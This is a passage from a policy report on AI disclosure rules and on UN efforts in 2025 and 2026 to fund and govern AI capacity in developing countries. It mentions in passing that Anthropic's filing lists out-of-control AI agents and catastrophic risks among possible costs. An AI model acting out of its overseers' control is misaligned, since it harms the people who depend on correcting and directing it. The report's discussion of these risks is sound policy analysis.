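Injuries and tonnes of carbon are easy to count, and regulators were already collecting both. The results therefore support mandatory reporting of AI's electricity use and accidents much better than they support reporting on inclusion. There is also evidence against "comply or explain" rules, which let companies give reasons for not disclosing. *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World* (Krueger et al., 2024) found that ESG disclosure mandates made companies' shares easier to trade. The effect was strongest where governments, not stock exchanges, imposed the mandate, and where companies did not have the option to explain instead of comply.

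### The retreat from ESG rules

UNCTAD recommended the ESG model just as governments were weakening it. The EU's sustainability reporting directive would have covered about 50,000 companies. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in annual turnover, which excludes most of the 50,000. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, paused it a month later when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in March 2025. A federal court had already struck down a comply-or-explain rule on board diversity for companies listed on Nasdaq, as many technology companies are.

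In the EU, the main complaint was cost, especially for smaller companies, as UNCTAD had anticipated. The largest AI companies are well above the new European thresholds, so a disclosure rule that applied only to them would avoid much of this objection. It would still need political support, and the United States, where most of these companies are based, has withdrawn its support for the federal climate rule.

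### Anthropic's prospectus

Another limitation of stock exchange rules is that they don't cover unlisted companies. Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street*, reported in August that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions or published a sustainability report. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which are listed, all report their emissions.

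On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The company said in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had applied to list on Nasdaq, and it amended the filing on 2 November. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It had also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Price cuts and discounts had cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

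The public learned much less about the effects of that spending. In *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO*, Worland (2026) found that Anthropic was relying on gas to power its planned data centres but said little about the effect on the climate. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) cites a count that puts the filing's risk section at 69,800 words, or about 30 per cent of the whole. The section treats job losses and out-of-control AI agents as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, found one passing mention of people relying too heavily on AI and none of workers losing their skills.

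Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. But the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company mentioned this only briefly and played down the danger.

These gaps follow from the purpose of the document. American securities law requires companies to disclose what would matter to a reasonable investor, while UNCTAD is concerned with the effects on everyone else. Harm to others also matters to investors when it leads to lawsuits or lost customers, and investor disclosure has the advantage that a company can be liable for false statements in it. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", to cover what investor disclosure leaves out. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so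 Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti says its reports so far describe effort more than results.

A law can also apply to companies whether or not they are listed. California's SB 253 covers American companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Their first reports are due on 10 November 2026, according to *Corporate Disclosure of Climate Data* by CARB, the state's air regulator. The reports must cover emissions from a company's own operations (Scope 1) and from the energy it buys (Scope 2). In November 2025 a federal appeals court suspended a companion law on climate risk but refused to suspend SB 253, according to Deloitte's *California Climate Legislation Update*.

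Even so, the first reports may leave out much of an AI developer's footprint. If a developer rents computing from a cloud company, the emissions usually count as the cloud company's own and as the developer's supply-chain (Scope 3) emissions. Scope 3 reporting doesn't start until 2027, according to Proskauer's *CARB Defers Initial SB 253 GHG Emissions Reporting Deadline* (2026).

### The EU, California and the OECD

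Governments have also made disclosure rules specifically for AI. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before UNCTAD published its proposal. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The OECD launched its reporting framework in February 2025 for companies to show how they apply the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI.

| | Who reports | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
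|---|---|---|---|
| UNCTAD's proposal | AI companies, especially those with large systems | Impact assessments and reports on how systems work | Fines or limits on deployment; no amounts given |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | A summary of the training data | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | A report on each new model and, from the larger developers, a safety framework | $1 million per violation |
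| OECD framework | Any organisation that volunteers | Answers to a questionnaire | None |

The EU law is the closest in strength to UNCTAD's idea, but it gives regulators far more information than it gives the public. A developer must record how it designed and tested a model and how much energy the model used, and must show these records to the EU's AI Office on request. The public gets the training-data summary, which includes a list of the websites the developer took the most text from. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report accidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers followed a year later.

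The EU also uses something like comply or explain. A developer can sign a code of practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done, or show that it meets the law in another way. Meta refused to sign. The AI Office, unlike a shareholder reading an explanation, can reject Meta's alternative and seek a fine.

SB 53 makes more information public, but on a narrower subject. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Each developer writes its own safety framework and is liable for breaking it. Companies may withhold trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety. This reasonably answers the objection that disclosure helps rivals and attackers,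 although the company decides first what to withhold.

The OECD framework covers the widest range of subjects, including work on social and environmental problems. About 20 organisations took part in the first round in 2025, and the OECD publishes their answers without auditing them. None of these three sets of rules requires a developer to publish an assessment of its model's effects on jobs.

### Transparency scores

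By one measure, voluntary disclosure has been getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 items, such as whether they say where their training data came from. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power and the effects of their models on society, which are also the subjects that interest UNCTAD most.

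Some of the fall may come from a change in the test. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that 2025 was the first year in which the researchers revised the original items, and that they scored several companies for the first time. The revision may also explain part of Meta's drop from 60 to 31. Comparing companies within a single year is more reliable, because all of them faced the same questions. The gap between them suggests that a developer can disclose far more than most do and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that such firms are considerably more transparent than those that serve consumers, perhaps because business customers demand more information.

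### The UN's environmental initiative

On 23 June 2026, at London Climate Action Week, Secretary-General António Guterres took up one part of the disclosure agenda by proposing an AI Environmental Transparency Initiative. He called on every major AI company to measure and publish the carbon, water and land footprints of its systems, and to commit to running every data centre on renewable energy by 2030 (United Nations, *LONDON / GUTERRES CLIMATE AND ENERGY*, 2026). He repeated the call in July at the opening of the Global Dialogue in Geneva, where he said a few companies had "taken first steps" but didn't name them (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*, automatic transcript).

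The initiative overlaps with UNCTAD's June 2025 brief, but UN University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026) attributes the idea to a report that the university's water institute had published earlier in the month of the launch. Guterres did not ask for audits or penalties.

Companies would also need to measure their environmental impact in the same way. Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, told Axios that she would like "one holistic interoperable standard", yet de Vries-Gao ranked Amazon last of the four large companies for transparency, partly because it doesn't publish its electricity use. In 2026 the ITU issued guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems, which could become such a standard if governments or large customers required companies to use them.

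In October 2026, Türkiye, which held the presidency of the UN climate conference COP31, released a voluntary pledge on AI and the climate, as Wright (2026) reported in *Voluntary pledge to harness AI to advance climate action*. Governments that sign the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* can tick a box to say that they will "progressively request" energy and environmental data from AI providers, but they can also sign without ticking it.

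## Mid-2025 to December 2026: what the UN and governments did next

In July 2025, three months after UNCTAD published its proposals, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the General Assembly the financing options that member states had requested in the Global Digital Compact. His report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), cites UNCTAD's report in a footnote to support its point that many countries lack the means to design, build and use AI. Guterres proposed a fund to help each of the poorest countries build a small AI capacity of its own, but did not take up the "CERN for AI".

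### The Global Fund for AI

Guterres sorted countries into five tiers by their progress with AI. Countries in the bottom two tiers find it very hard to borrow from private investors because investors expect the returns to be too low.

| Tier | Typical situation | Likely source of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable electricity and internet, few experts, usually no national AI strategy | Taxes, aid and philanthropy |
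| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic computing in universities or ministries, first pilot projects | Taxes, aid and philanthropy |
| 2, "AI ready" | National data centres or computing clusters, some start-ups | Development banks and philanthropy alongside private investors |
| 3, "AI-enabled" | AI in wide use, good access to advanced cloud computing | Development banks alongside private investors |
| 4, "AI developers" | Companies that train large models, world-class universities | Private shares and loans |

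To leave tier 0, a country would need what Guterres called a "minimum irreducible" capacity. This means enough computing power, data, skilled people and ready-made models to run pilot projects, and a national strategy. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy. The Global Fund for AI would start with $1 billion to $3 billion in voluntary contributions and spend two to four years moving a group of countries up to tier 1.

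The UN counts 92 states as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands. If they all shared the money equally, each would get between $11 million and $33 million. At $50,000 a chip, the price assumed earlier for the shared facility, $11 million buys 220 chips and leaves nothing for teachers or electricity. A single facility could buy 20,000 chips with the same $1 billion. This supports the argument Rebeca Grynspan made as head of UNCTAD, that countries should share what they can't each build. Guterres wanted some machines in every country because he thought they would strengthen its autonomy and help local firms. He would add rented cloud computing for the poorest countries, and donated computing time where it was offered.

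His most unusual idea for raising money was a self-imposed levy, under which a group of large technology platforms would donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of their "relevant technology transactions". He did not define that term. To raise $1 billion, the platforms would need $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $2 trillion at the higher one. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had revenue of about $1.6 trillion in their 2025 financial years. Even if all of that revenue counted, the four companies would raise only $160 million to $800 million a year.

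Payment companies handle much larger sums. Visa's customers made about $14 trillion of payments in its 2025 financial year, and 0.01 per cent of that is $1.4 billion. But Visa keeps only a small fee on each payment, so the donation would take 3.5 per cent of its revenue of about $40 billion. That is too much to be "virtually imperceptible" to shareholders, as Guterres hoped the levy would be. He compared it to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, or about $130 million a year. That charge is a weak precedent for a voluntary levy, because governments such as France require passengers to pay it.

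Guterres also suggested bonds like those that finance vaccines. Investors would put up the money at once, and donor governments would promise to repay them over 10 to 20 years. This could work for a data-centre building, but donors would still be paying for the chips inside it long after they were obsolete. Under another option, creditors would cancel part of a country's debt if it spent the same amount on AI.

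The Fund does not exist yet. Guterres asked for $3 billion for it at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and in July the UN's Scientific Panel on AI still described it as a proposal. In September the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to improve access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). There is no sign that any of that money is for the Fund, or that anyone else has pledged to it.

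### The General Assembly's resolution and UNCTAD's conference

Governments found it easier to agree on talks. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue that member states had promised in the Compact. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Dialogue's agenda includes computing skills in developing countries, transparency, open-source software, open data and open AI models. UNCTAD's proposals fit this agenda well, although most of these items come from the Compact and earlier UN texts.

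The consensus did not last. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

UNCTAD's member states met in Geneva in October 2025 for the ministerial conference that sets its work programme every four years. They adopted the Geneva Consensus for a Just and Sustainable Economic Order. Such an agreement directs UNCTAD's research and technical help, but it can't oblige governments to build or fund a computing facility.

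The CSTD's working group on data governance is more relevant to the connected repositories that UNCTAD wants. Half its members come from governments and half from companies, civil society, universities and other organisations. Member states asked it to look at common principles, compatibility between data systems, the sharing of benefits and the flow of data across borders. These questions affect repositories in practice because hospitals in two countries, for example, can't easily pool patient records if the countries' laws define personal data differently. The group was due to report to the General Assembly at the session that opened in September 2026.

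### The Scientific Panel's evidence

In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published newer figures on the concentration that worried UNCTAD. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent and all other countries together had 10 per cent. Companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models. These figures are much better evidence than UNCTAD's figure of 90 per cent for Nvidia, though they exclude clusters that their owners have kept secret.

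The Panel was less careful about the 118 countries, writing, with a citation to UNCTAD, that they "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". It did not mention that the original count excluded the UN's own initiatives. A few days later, the Panel presented the report at a UN dialogue that all 118 countries could attend.

The Panel wrote that developing AI now takes so much money, energy, data and talent that coalitions of countries may have to pool them. UNCTAD gave a similar reason for proposing a shared facility, but the Panel did not recommend one, because its mandate is to assess evidence and leave policy to governments. The Panel also expected national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models. If so, a facility's members could have plenty of chips but still lack the best models, unless they could train their own.

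Like the Advisory Body, the Panel distinguished degrees of openness in AI models. It said countries benefit from downloading a model's weights because they can keep sensitive data at home and the developer can't later cut them off. It also warned that the risk of misuse matters more as open models gain dangerous abilities.

The Panel also gave a reason for UNCTAD's interest in audits. Government experts mostly see the safety tests that developers choose to show them, so without independent testing the public depends largely on developers' goodwill. The Panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders test. Its argument is a stronger case for giving auditors access to models than for asking companies to publish longer reports.

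### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries took part in the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations. They had spent six months preparing, and governments, companies and other groups had sent more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Since four of UNCTAD's five proposals are about capacity, governments were the most likely to support them, and would also have to provide much of the money.

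El Salvador's government has given students more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets, Vice-President Félix Ulloa said in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), an automatic transcript. He said students use Google's classroom software and a free AI tutor from Elon Musk's company xAI, but some in mountainous areas could not get online and played solitaire on their new laptops. Those students needed an internet connection before a shared supercomputer could help them.

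Earlier in the session, a UN disaster risk official warned countries against depending on technologies they can't examine, adapt or govern. El Salvador's tutor shows why governments accept some dependence anyway. It is free and pupils can use it now, whereas a public alternative would cost money and take years to build.

The Dialogue's co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, as the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) recounts. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw views converging:

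- AI could do much for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access;
- gaps in connectivity, computing power, data and skills still decide which countries benefit, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential;
- everyone involved must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system;
- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

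The point about gaps matches UNCTAD's diagnosis almost exactly, but the co-chairs did not adopt any of UNCTAD's remedies. Their four areas don't include a shared computing facility, a duty on companies to report, or open-source models, although open-source models were on the agenda. The summary also records speakers' calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, but these calls don't commit anyone to invest.

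One reason for this caution is that governments still disagree about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", in the co-chairs' words. A country can support capacity-building in general without deciding who should run it, but to support a facility like CERN, it would have to accept a particular institution, including its membership, voting rules and costs.

### What governments and campaigners want

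The United States sent officials below ministerial level to Geneva. According to Tanner and colleagues, Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, called for faster adoption of AI, economic growth and uses that protect liberty. The European Commission's representative, Roberto Viola, wanted independent science to be the common basis for policy and warned against a race to the bottom on rules.

Developing countries want more computing power, and in September Reuters reported that they were also calling for a greater role in writing the rules on AI, in a story carried by Dunya News as *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). In Geneva, the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked governments to carry out their existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026*,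 2026). UNCTAD's chapter can fairly be criticised on the same points, since it sets no budget or deadline for the facility.

Some campaigners object to the direction of the whole effort. Two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, called in their *Joint statement* (2026) for AI development led by the global South, based on rights and within environmental limits. A Tech Policy Press commentary makes a stronger criticism in its title, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*.

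That charge has some merit. In the week of the Dialogue, the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, held the first meeting of a commission on spreading access to AI. Its roughly 44 members include presidents, prime ministers, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Andy Jassy of Amazon. Companies like theirs own most of the equipment that developing countries lack, so leaving them out would be impractical. But a commission that needs the technology giants' help is badly placed to be the counterweight to them that UNCTAD had wanted.

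### China, the United States and the regional coalitions

China has gone further than the UN in building a new institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in July 2025, where Chinese officials also released a plan for cooperation on computing, open technology and security, among other areas. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. The plan overlaps with UNCTAD's proposals, and China presents the organisation as a way to help other countries develop. The main difference is political, because UNCTAD wanted developing countries to depend less on the leaders in AI, and China is one of the two leaders.

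The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit, and 34 countries joined the United States in a separate statement in favour of AI-led growth. Pax Silica is about trade between suppliers and trusted buyers, so it has little in common with a public research facility. But smaller countries don't necessarily see it as a rival to the UN. El Salvador, for example, joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue in Geneva.

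Regional groups have come closer to UNCTAD's idea of sharing. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, recommends "compute coalitions", in which interested countries pool machines and expertise. Its examples are the EU's plan for AI infrastructure, a Brazilian plan that supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African "AI factory" that develops models in African languages. The African scheme also charges in local currencies. This helps customers because cloud companies often charge in dollars, so computing time can become much more expensive when the local currency falls. Such a coalition can begin with a few willing members, but uninvited countries get nothing from it, a problem that UNCTAD's shared facility was meant to avoid.

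For Africa, the most ambitious funding scheme is the AI 10 Billion Initiative of the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme. It aims to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035, or about $1 billion a year, which is the top of the range that the UN's Advisory Body had estimated for AI capacity-building worldwide. Whitehead (2026) reported in October, in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, that the initiative had begun to move into implementation, starting with five countries. In development finance, "mobilise" usually includes loans and private investment. Countries have to repay loans, so $10 billion raised in this way would be worth less to them than $10 billion in grants. The initiative has the backing of a development bank, unlike UNCTAD's facility and the Global Fund.

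### The UN's finances and the second Dialogue

The UN can't fill the gap from its own budget, so the Fund depends on donors. Member states owed the UN a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, and in January 2026 Guterres warned them that it could run out of cash by July. The $3 billion he wants for AI is almost as much as the UN's regular budget for 2026, which is $3.45 billion and covers everything from translation to human rights investigations.

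The Dialogue's future is uncertain. Participants pointed out to Tanner and colleagues that the General Assembly has authorised only one more meeting. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, and according to Chatham House, his successor could give the Dialogue a lower priority but could not abolish it alone.

The second meeting will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside the UN's annual forum on science, technology and innovation. In October the President of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, to chair it. Their task is harder than that of López and Tammsaar, who only had to summarise what others said. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), Williams and Cha must hold talks among governments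 to agree "common understandings" on priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

The Scientific Panel plans to publish a brief on AI and the environment before then, which could help governments agree on what companies should measure. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested aiming for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, meaning just enough agreement for different countries' rules to work together. Chatham House thinks governments could achieve this with shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation and compatible accident reports. A company could then prepare one set of documents for several countries. UNCTAD wanted common standards of this kind in place before governments made disclosure mandatory.
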